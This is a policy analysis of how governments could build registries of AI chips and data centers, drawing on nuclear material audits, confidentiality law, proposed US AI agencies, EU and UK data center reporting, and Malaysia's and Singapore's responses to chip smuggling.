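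Auditors have found worse problems than retyping. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Accounting for Government-Owned Nuclear Materials Provided to NonDepartment Domestic Facilities* (2001) examined material that the department had lent or leased to more than 300 facilities at universities, companies and other agencies. The department and the NRC shared responsibility for tracking the material held by the license holders among them. The auditors had already noticed apparent errors in the database.

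The next year's audit covered all of the department's nuclear tracking. It found about 50 systems that were not fully integrated and cost $217 million a year to run, according to Route Fifty's *Nuclear safety agency rejects IT audit* (2002). Even without adjusting for inflation, that is almost as much as BIS's 2026 budget. The inspector general recommended a coordinated approach, but the nuclear agency rejected the recommendations.

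A follow-up audit in 2009 found that the Energy Department could not accurately account for the material at 15 of the 40 facilities reviewed. Government Executive's *IG* (2009) reports that some institutions had told the department in 2004 that they held less material than its records showed. Officials wrote off the differences, including 20.6 kilograms of enriched uranium and 45 grams of plutonium, without investigating. The department also had no record that one academic institution had lent another a 32-gram plutonium-beryllium source, and it had not completed key reforms that it promised after the 2001 audit.

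An official who treated the Ohio discrepancy like that would change the shipment total from 46,000 chips to 40,000 and close the case. The registry would then match the operator's declaration but lose track of the undeclared, resold and stolen chips.

The audits do not prove that sharing the database caused these failures. The material was a small part of the national inventory, and the department could have investigated the differences itself. But the department owned material held by NRC-licensed companies and universities, so each agency may have found it easier to assume that the other was monitoring it. A joint chip registry would need a named official with a legal duty to explain each discrepancy, and a rule against writing off missing chips without an investigation.

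### Secrets that agencies cannot pool

A registry that combined existing government files would have to follow the terms on which each agency collected them. The Export Control Reform Act keeps license applications and investigation files from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The act restricts sharing within the government less. BIS already shows applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the act provides for enforcement agencies to exchange information. But BIS would have weaker grounds for giving a license file to grid planners or model testers, because they do not enforce export law.

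The Defense Production Act is stricter. An official who willfully discloses a confidential answer without the president's determination risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, the same penalty a company faces for refusing to answer. Lawyers could argue that passing the answer to another agency is not a disclosure, but an official who might go to prison would probably wait for the president's determination.

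The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authorization, whatever law they collected it under. Violators can go to prison and lose their jobs. The size of a company's cluster and the names of its suppliers would often count as confidential. Congress can allow sharing by naming in the registry law who may receive each field. But the act does not cover employees of a state utility commission or a private grid operator, so Congress would have to set separate confidentiality duties and penalties for them.

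The EIA's planned promise in its data center survey is harder to work around because it rules out any use of the answers in enforcement. Congress could change the promise for future surveys, but breaking it for answers companies had already given would damage trust in all federal statistics.

It would be easier to ask companies for the information again. A new declaration form could state from the start which agencies will see which answers, so nobody would have to reinterpret an old promise. This would duplicate some work, but probably not much. If data centers spent as long on a registry form as the EIA expects them to spend on its survey, the total would be about the full-time work of six people. Counting and tracing the chips would take longer, but companies would have to do that under any registry.

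The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed ways for BIS to share reports made under its 2024 rule on large models and clusters. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended written criteria for what BIS should share and with whom. BIS could also tag groups of reports on a particular issue for specific recipients for a limited period. A more ambitious version would make BIS a clearing house that sorted and processed safety and security reports before passing them on.

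For a compute registry, tagging entries for specific recipients would work better than sending every agency a full copy. BIS could tag new Ohio sites' megawatt figures for the grid operator PJM until the sites opened. But with BIS as the clearing house, everyone else would depend on its judgment about what matters. If it were under pressure to protect a company, it could fail to forward that company's entry. The law would need to guarantee some transfers, such as sending every large discrepancy to an outside auditor.

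IAPS also wanted BIS to accept voluntary reports from companies' employees and from third parties. This may be its most useful idea for a registry, because a technician who works in the data center may know exactly which racks the operator left out, while an inspector would have to rely on random checks. IAPS also proposed letting BIS request reports between the quarterly deadlines, so a registry holder could follow up on a tip at once.

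### One map of every cluster

A complete registry would be more useful to saboteurs, thieves and foreign intelligence services than Epoch AI's public catalog of large sites, because it would also list smaller and better hidden sites, the companies renting each data hall, and the network links whose loss would do the most damage. Leaked serial numbers would also help smugglers, who could copy a valid number from a chip in Ohio onto one they had diverted to China.

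Every additional copy increases the danger. If each of *n* agencies has an independent probability *q* of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Assuming each agency has a 2 percent risk of a leak each year, eight agencies with full copies would have a 15 percent chance of at least one leak a year. The risk stays nearer to 2 percent if one body holds the registry and the others send it questions. But a single database is a more valuable target than any of the partial files agencies hold now, so it needs better protection than those files have.

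The registry's holder could store addresses and serial numbers in separate systems, linked only by a random code for each site. Someone who broke into one system would learn either where the clusters are or which chips exist, but could not match them. A few officials would need both systems to reconcile records and plan inspections, and the holder could log each time they used the two together so that an auditor could check. The third-party operator that CSET proposes for location checks could run one of the systems.

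### The Department of Energy as overseer

Several bills would give the Department of Energy a role in AI oversight. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to a summary by Congress Docket. That process would be slower than the quick updates MIRI wanted. Another bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the department to test systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn. Both bills concern models, so the department would still need separate authority to trace chips.

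Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the Department of Energy would collect and publish data on AI data centers. Publication would let outsiders check the totals, but if the department had to publish everything it collected, it could not safely ask for serial numbers or the locations of individual halls.

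The senators' 2024 arguments for the Energy Department still hold. The department also has more experience than Commerce in keeping a national inventory of dangerous materials, although the audits of that inventory, NMMSS, weaken this argument. The main objection is that the department's national laboratories own large clusters. The IAEA advises that a national nuclear authority should not run the plants it oversees, and an Energy Department registry would break the equivalent rule for compute from the start. Congress could have an outside body check the department's own entries, but that body would need the skills to hold a registry itself.

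### A department with a pause attached

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI systems that outperform humans across most tasks or could destroy humanity. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements.

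*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists the department's tasks as monitoring frontier systems and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The list does not include a register of chips or data centers, but the department would need one, or access to someone else's. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and the 4,000 undeclared chips in Ohio could reach that total in 12 days. Officials who could see only the companies' development plans would have no independent way to detect such a training run.

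Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The government would therefore most need evidence of compliance before the department could collect it, so BIS or another existing agency would have to keep a registry in the meantime. Politicians who wanted the pause to last could also prolong it by holding up the department's budget or appointments.

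The maximum penalties, 20 years in prison and the dissolution of a company, would frighten most executives, but prosecutors would still have to find the hidden training run. Unlike Commerce, a new cabinet department would have no mission to sell chips or promote exports. But the president could dismiss its secretary just as easily, and might favor a company whose records the department holds.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on narrower AI rules. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

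### Commissioners who license computing

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed an independent commission with much more direct authority over chips. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would take the AI safety institute out of the Commerce Department and turn it into a regulator. The president would nominate several commissioners to staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Fees from the companies it regulated could fund the commission.

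The commission would issue three kinds of license, for training large models, for operating large amounts of computing power and for building applications on licensed models. The compute license would apply to cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 operations per second and would require them to track their hardware and check their customers. About 100 H100s reach that threshold when computing with 16-bit numbers, and it is a thousandth of the threshold in S. 5616. The hypothetical buyer's 1,024 chips would be well above the license threshold.

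Licensing would let ControlAI's commission shut down a domestic cluster whose owner refuses to account for its chips, a power no current American agency has. Nuclear authorities rely on the same threat. Licensing would also expose the commission to the pressure from applicants that the NRC faced. If the commission fell behind on licenses, its leaders might move staff away from checking serial numbers, and few companies would complain. Congress could limit this danger by giving the registry its own budget and a director who did not handle license applications.

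The commission would have the same strengths and weaknesses as FERC. Congress could still limit the commission's spending, and its members' fixed terms would protect them only if the courts upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss them.

ControlAI acknowledges in a footnote that moving the institute has many advantages and drawbacks. It would accept keeping the institute in Commerce, putting it in Energy or Homeland Security, or creating a committee like CFIUS. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies because rules that protect Americans from military and intelligence data collection would make it hard for either to work with American companies. Those rules are also a reason to give the military a separate register for its own clusters and have another body register civilian clusters.

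### The price of starting again

A new body would be easier to fund than to staff. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for an office that would also have reviewed models. That is five times CAISSI's 2026 appropriation but about a fifth of BIS's budget. If Congress recovered the $50 million from the 1,400 data centers that the EIA expects to survey, each would pay about $36,000, or roughly 0.1 percent of the price of 1,024 new H100s. But the new body would have to compete with CAISSI, BIS and the companies for the same few engineers.

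Delay is a more serious problem with creating a new agency. Congress has considered how to organize AI oversight since at least April 2023, when Senator Michael Bennet introduced the *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act* (2023) to set up a task force on the question. Even after a law passes, a new agency needs an office, a confirmed leader and approved forms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened only 100 days after President Ford signed the law creating it, but it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and a working system of licenses. A new compute agency could not take over a domestic chip registry in the same way, because no existing staff runs one.

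Every month without a registry makes the first inventory harder to reconcile. If the Ohio operator sold its 16 racks before the new body opened, and neither party recorded the serial numbers, the registry's holder might never be able to show that a chip seized from a smuggler came from that sale. Congress could prevent much of this loss by requiring sellers, owners and resellers to keep shipping records and serial numbers from the day it passes the law, even if no one has decided where to send them.

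Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on what a new body would fix. A new body could have a single mission, proper inspection powers and a law written for domestic chips. But Congress could give BIS the same powers by amending its existing laws, and it could separate the registry from BIS's export work without building a new department. Only changing who appoints and dismisses the registry's head would address the political pressure on BIS, and of the proposed new bodies, only ControlAI's commission attempts that.

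Congress could also start the registry at BIS and move it to a commission after a few years. BIS would write the forms and hire the first auditors, and the commission would take over working records, as the NRC did. The move might never happen, because the White House would have little reason to give up control of a registry that was running well. Congress would need to set the transfer date and the commission's budget in the original law, and forbid BIS from collecting declarations after that date.

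## Countries that import their chips

An American registry could start from the sales records of Nvidia and AMD because both companies are subject to American law. Most countries buy their AI chips from abroad, so the seller is under another government's jurisdiction. The importing country's export control agency learns about a chip only if someone asks permission to re-export it.

To know how many chips should be in the country, a registry holder there needs a simple sum:

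chips that should be present = arrivals − lawful departures − retirements.

An export control agency can supply only records of chips leaving the country. Customs tracks the chips that arrive, and may have a fuller record of them than BIS does. In the earlier example of a Malaysian cloud company, American export filings covered the 3,000 chips that came from California but not the 4,000 from Taiwan. Malaysian customs would have import declarations for all 7,000.

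Those declarations may not mention AI chips, however, because the international tariff codes put AI servers in the same category as ordinary computers. Most large trading countries have also abolished tariffs on computers under a World Trade Organization agreement, so their customs officers have little revenue to gain by checking the contents. Brazil did not join that agreement and has more reason to check. To count imported chips, a government could require importers to state the chip model and serial numbers on the declaration or to apply for an import permit.

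### Malaysia's permit for departing chips

Malaysia began by regulating chips that leave the country. On July 14, 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports of high-performance AI chips of American origin would need a permit. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) extends the requirement to chips that only pass through the country.

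The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower. It requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction or go to people involved in such work. The ministry then decides whether they may apply for a permit for the shipment. Law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out that it is therefore unclear how closely the ministry will examine chips going to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. The directive covers chips from any country, although the announcement mentions only American ones.

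Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, exporters must fill in a form if a chip meets the technical specification or if they cannot tell whether it does. That step does not mention suspicion. A company sending 500 H100s to an online retailer in Shanghai would therefore need a permit under the announcement and have to submit the form under the guideline, but might owe no notice under the directive. How complete Malaysia's records are depends on which document exporters follow.

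The form goes by email to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, an office within MITI. It asks for the following:

| Subject | What the exporter enters | What a registry would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Model, maker, country of origin, quantity | Serial numbers |
| Sender | Company, registration number, contact person | The data center the chips came from |
| Recipient | End user, address, intended use | The end user's parent company |
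| Route | Ports, dates, carrier, tracking number | Proof of arrival |
| American permission | Any re-export authorization | Nothing more |

The form records a single shipment quite well and requires more detail about the route than an American license application does. But if the secretariat approved the export of 500 chips, it could not later tell from the form whether a chip seized in Shanghai was one of them.

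A company that deliberately fails to give notice risks a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), and an individual risks up to 10 years in prison. The maximum fine is less than a sixth of the price of 1,024 new H100s, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

### What Malaysia could not see

The permit system's limits became obvious in November 2026, when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and six related firms over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. MITI said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that the review would apply Malaysian law. To find chips that left without a permit, officials need to know how many arrived and how many are still in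 the country.

*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers reveal their customers. Industry sources estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. The American company therefore has a contractual right to customer information that Malaysian law does not require data centers to give the government.

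On November 12 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. Applicants to build a data center would disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. These are several of the main fields of a compute registry. But an applicant can give only a planned number of GPUs, much like an American developer applying for a grid connection. The law would also need to cover existing data centers and require updates when chips arrive, move or break.

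Malaysia has a list of sites to start from. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports 117 approved data center projects. The government has since ordered their operators not to host or do business with the blacklisted firms. It could also ask the same operators for their chips' serial numbers, and a small team could read the replies.

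MITI would be an awkward choice to hold the registry, though. The ministry describes itself as the main promoter of investment in Malaysia, and data centers made up 43.9 percent of all approved investment in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centers had stalled in the week the Megaspeed affair broke. A MITI official who found that 5,000 chips were missing would put the ministry's most successful industry at risk. The US Department of Commerce has the same kind of conflict, but chip exports are a much smaller part of its work than data centers are of MITI's.

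### Europe starts from electricity

Customs records are a weaker source for a national registry in the European Union. A server can enter the EU at Rotterdam, clear Dutch customs and travel to Frankfurt without a German customs declaration. Export licensing usually doesn't record the move either, because most trade between member states needs no license.

Export law varies too. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU cannot itself order new controls on semiconductor technology, but that member states can add items to their own control lists for reasons of public security. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Most allied governments' lists follow international agreements, and adding an item to those agreements can take up to three years. If a chip is not on a country's list, exporting it may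 not create a license file either.

The EU has gone further in collecting energy data. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, except those used only for defense or civil protection. The reports go into a European database. The threshold is equivalent to about 400 H100s, half that of the survey the EIA plans in the United States. The hypothetical buyer's 1,024 chips would be well above the EU threshold.

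Operators must report the site's name, owner, operator, location, floor area, installed computing power, and yearly electricity and water use. They also report waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic and a general measure of server capacity. They do not have to report the number or type of AI chips, so a registry holder could use the database to check declarations but not to replace them.

Only about a third of the data centers required to report did so in the first round, which covered 2023. Member states enforce the requirement, so the risk to an operator of ignoring it varies by country. A registry holder using these reports to check chip declarations would have had no power figures for most of the sites.

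The dispute over secrecy comes from a tension between two EU laws. The directive requires operators to publish their information, except what trade secret and confidentiality law protects. But a 2024 Commission regulation treats every site's figures as confidential, and the Commission publishes only totals. Data center companies argue that site-level figures would reveal their capacity to competitors and expose them to attack. Critics answer that the Aarhus Convention gives the public a right to environmental information, and that officials should judge trade secrecy claims case by case instead of accepting them for every site in advance.

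A compute registry could work with that secrecy, since its holder needs only to read the entries, not publish them. But EU lawmakers would have to explicitly allow registry officials to use energy returns to investigate missing chips. They would also have to accept that outside researchers could not use the site-level figures to catch the registry's mistakes.

### Exports and energy in one German agency

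Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) deals with both exports and energy. It licenses exports of military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and houses the Federal Office for Energy Efficiency. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law set up a national data center register that feeds the European database. The register covers data centers with at least 300 kilowatts of connected power, a lower threshold than the European one.

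BAFA also has experience with treaty inspectors, because it handles declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, much as BIS does in the United States. Its officials who have escorted foreign inspectors through chemical plants could presumably do the same in data halls.

Suppose a German company installs 1,024 H100s that entered the EU through Rotterdam. BAFA's licensing staff have no file on them, because nobody has exported them from Germany. The national register shows a site with about 1.3 megawatts of computing equipment. An official with access to both BAFA's files and the register still couldn't find the number of chips, their serial numbers or the seller. If the company later asked to export 200 of the chips to Brazil, BAFA would learn about those 200 but not the other 824.

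Combining the two kinds of record in one agency would therefore save less work than it seems, but it would still help officials check the sites themselves. An export officer who received an application from an unknown company could see whether the company ran a data center large enough to have owned the chips. German law would have to permit that use of the energy data, because working for the same agency does not give officials the right to read each other's files.

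BAFA has limited independence because it works under the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and can be given instructions by it. The ministry is also responsible for supporting German industry, including the companies that build data centers. If the ministry wanted to hide a site, it would have authority over the people keeping both records, whereas two agencies under different ministers could check each other.

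### Britain and China count different things

The United Kingdom controls its own border, so its tax and customs authority, HMRC, sees chips arriving from the EU as well as from Asia. HMRC publishes the names of importers by type of goods each month, so it can answer the question Malaysia's minister could not, although the tariff codes still group AI servers with other computers.

Four other British bodies have a partial view of the country's compute. The Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, licenses exports. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also houses the AI Security Institute, has overseen data centers as critical national infrastructure since September 2024. Ofgem regulates the electricity networks in Great Britain, but the network companies know who the individual customers are. The role of Ofcom, the communications regulator,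 comes from a cybersecurity bill that the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covered data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company ran the site only for its own use.

A rented hall in Manchester with 1,024 H100s would be above the lower threshold, while a bank or AI developer could run several thousand chips in its own building without reaching the higher one. Having two thresholds makes sense for cybersecurity rules, since a failure at a shared data center harms many customers. But a compute registry that used them would leave out some of the clusters that matter most. Parliament would need to set a separate threshold based on the number of chips, whichever body it chose to hold the registry.

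China counts computing capacity nationally, but its published figures are totals. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reports the number of server racks and the combined speed of the country's computers. The National Data Administration, which works under the state planning agency, publishes similar figures in its annual report on digital development. In mid-2025 MIIT put China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops (788 × 10^18 operations per second) on 16-bit numbers, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s.

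The National Data Administration put computing capacity at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024. The total for six months later was higher than new construction could explain. The earlier figure probably measures 32-bit operations, and an H100 is about 15 times faster at 16-bit calculations than at ordinary 32-bit ones. A foreign official who compared the two totals without checking the units would mistake the difference for an enormous secret build-up.

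Chinese officials also have an incentive to exaggerate computing capacity that American officials lack. In 2023 the central government set a target of more than 300 exaflops of total capacity by 2025, so a local official could please Beijing by reporting too much. An operator with smuggled American chips would be reluctant to list their serial numbers. The registry could therefore overstate total capacity while missing the chips that foreign governments most wanted to find.

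### Borrowing the exporter's list

On December 1, 2026, Johari told Malaysia's parliament that the government had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia chips. He argued that Malaysia could hardly enforce American rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the names would help Malaysia track shipments in a public registry.

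The United States, through BIS, now requires a license or a report for sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If it shared the buyers' names, chip models and quantities with these five governments, each would have something close to the seller's list that exposed the missing chips in Ohio. Small countries would gain the most, since they could start checking data centers without first building a system for import permits.

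The list would have gaps. The new license requirement does not cover chips that arrived before it took effect on November 19, 2026, or chips designed and made in China. The American forms do not routinely include serial numbers. BIS would also have to decide how much of a company's confidential information another government may see, and whether that government could keep it secret. A public registry of the kind Malaysia has in mind would make American officials more cautious.

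Singapore's experience shows how unreliable such help can be. In February 2025, its police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act on breaches of its own law, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Washington had information that could have helped. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June American agents and Singaporean officials checked on the company together, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Yet Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received "limited information or assistance"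 from the United States.

The US and the countries that import its chips depend on each other. BIS cannot send inspectors into a data hall in Johor or Singapore without the host's consent, and it has had very few officers in the region. An importer can offer access and local inspectors in return for sales data. Wong (2026) reports that Singapore and the US are now cooperating on enforcement and that Singapore is checking end users and documents (*S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

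The exporting country still has more leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in its November rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, add license requirements or lower their standing in the American export control system. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. The United States could punish one of these governments over losses that government has no records to confirm or dispute.

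The threat of losing access to chips could also discourage importing countries from keeping honest registries. If Malaysia found that 5,000 chips had disappeared, it might lose access to new ones by telling Washington, which might otherwise never find out. Companies face the same problem when they must declare their own violations, and the same remedy would help. The United States could promise not to penalize countries for losses they discover and report promptly, and reserve sanctions for governments that hide them.

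Political differences limit what the two sides will share. Malaysia has accepted the American rule for American companies but rejects limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). A Malaysian registry built for Washington would concentrate on Chinese customers. The Malaysian government may care just as much about American cloud companies' electricity use, or whether local universities can get any chips.

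An importing country that relies on the exporter's list also loses the ability to check it. Suppose BIS's files show 6,500 chips going to the Malaysian cloud company, when 7,000 arrived. If Malaysia copies the American figure into its registry, the two records will match and nobody will look for the other 500. If Malaysia first collects import declarations and serial numbers from the company, it will count 7,000 and have a reason to ask BIS about the difference. An importing country should therefore start its own count at customs and in its data centers before the American list arrives, then use the list to check that count.
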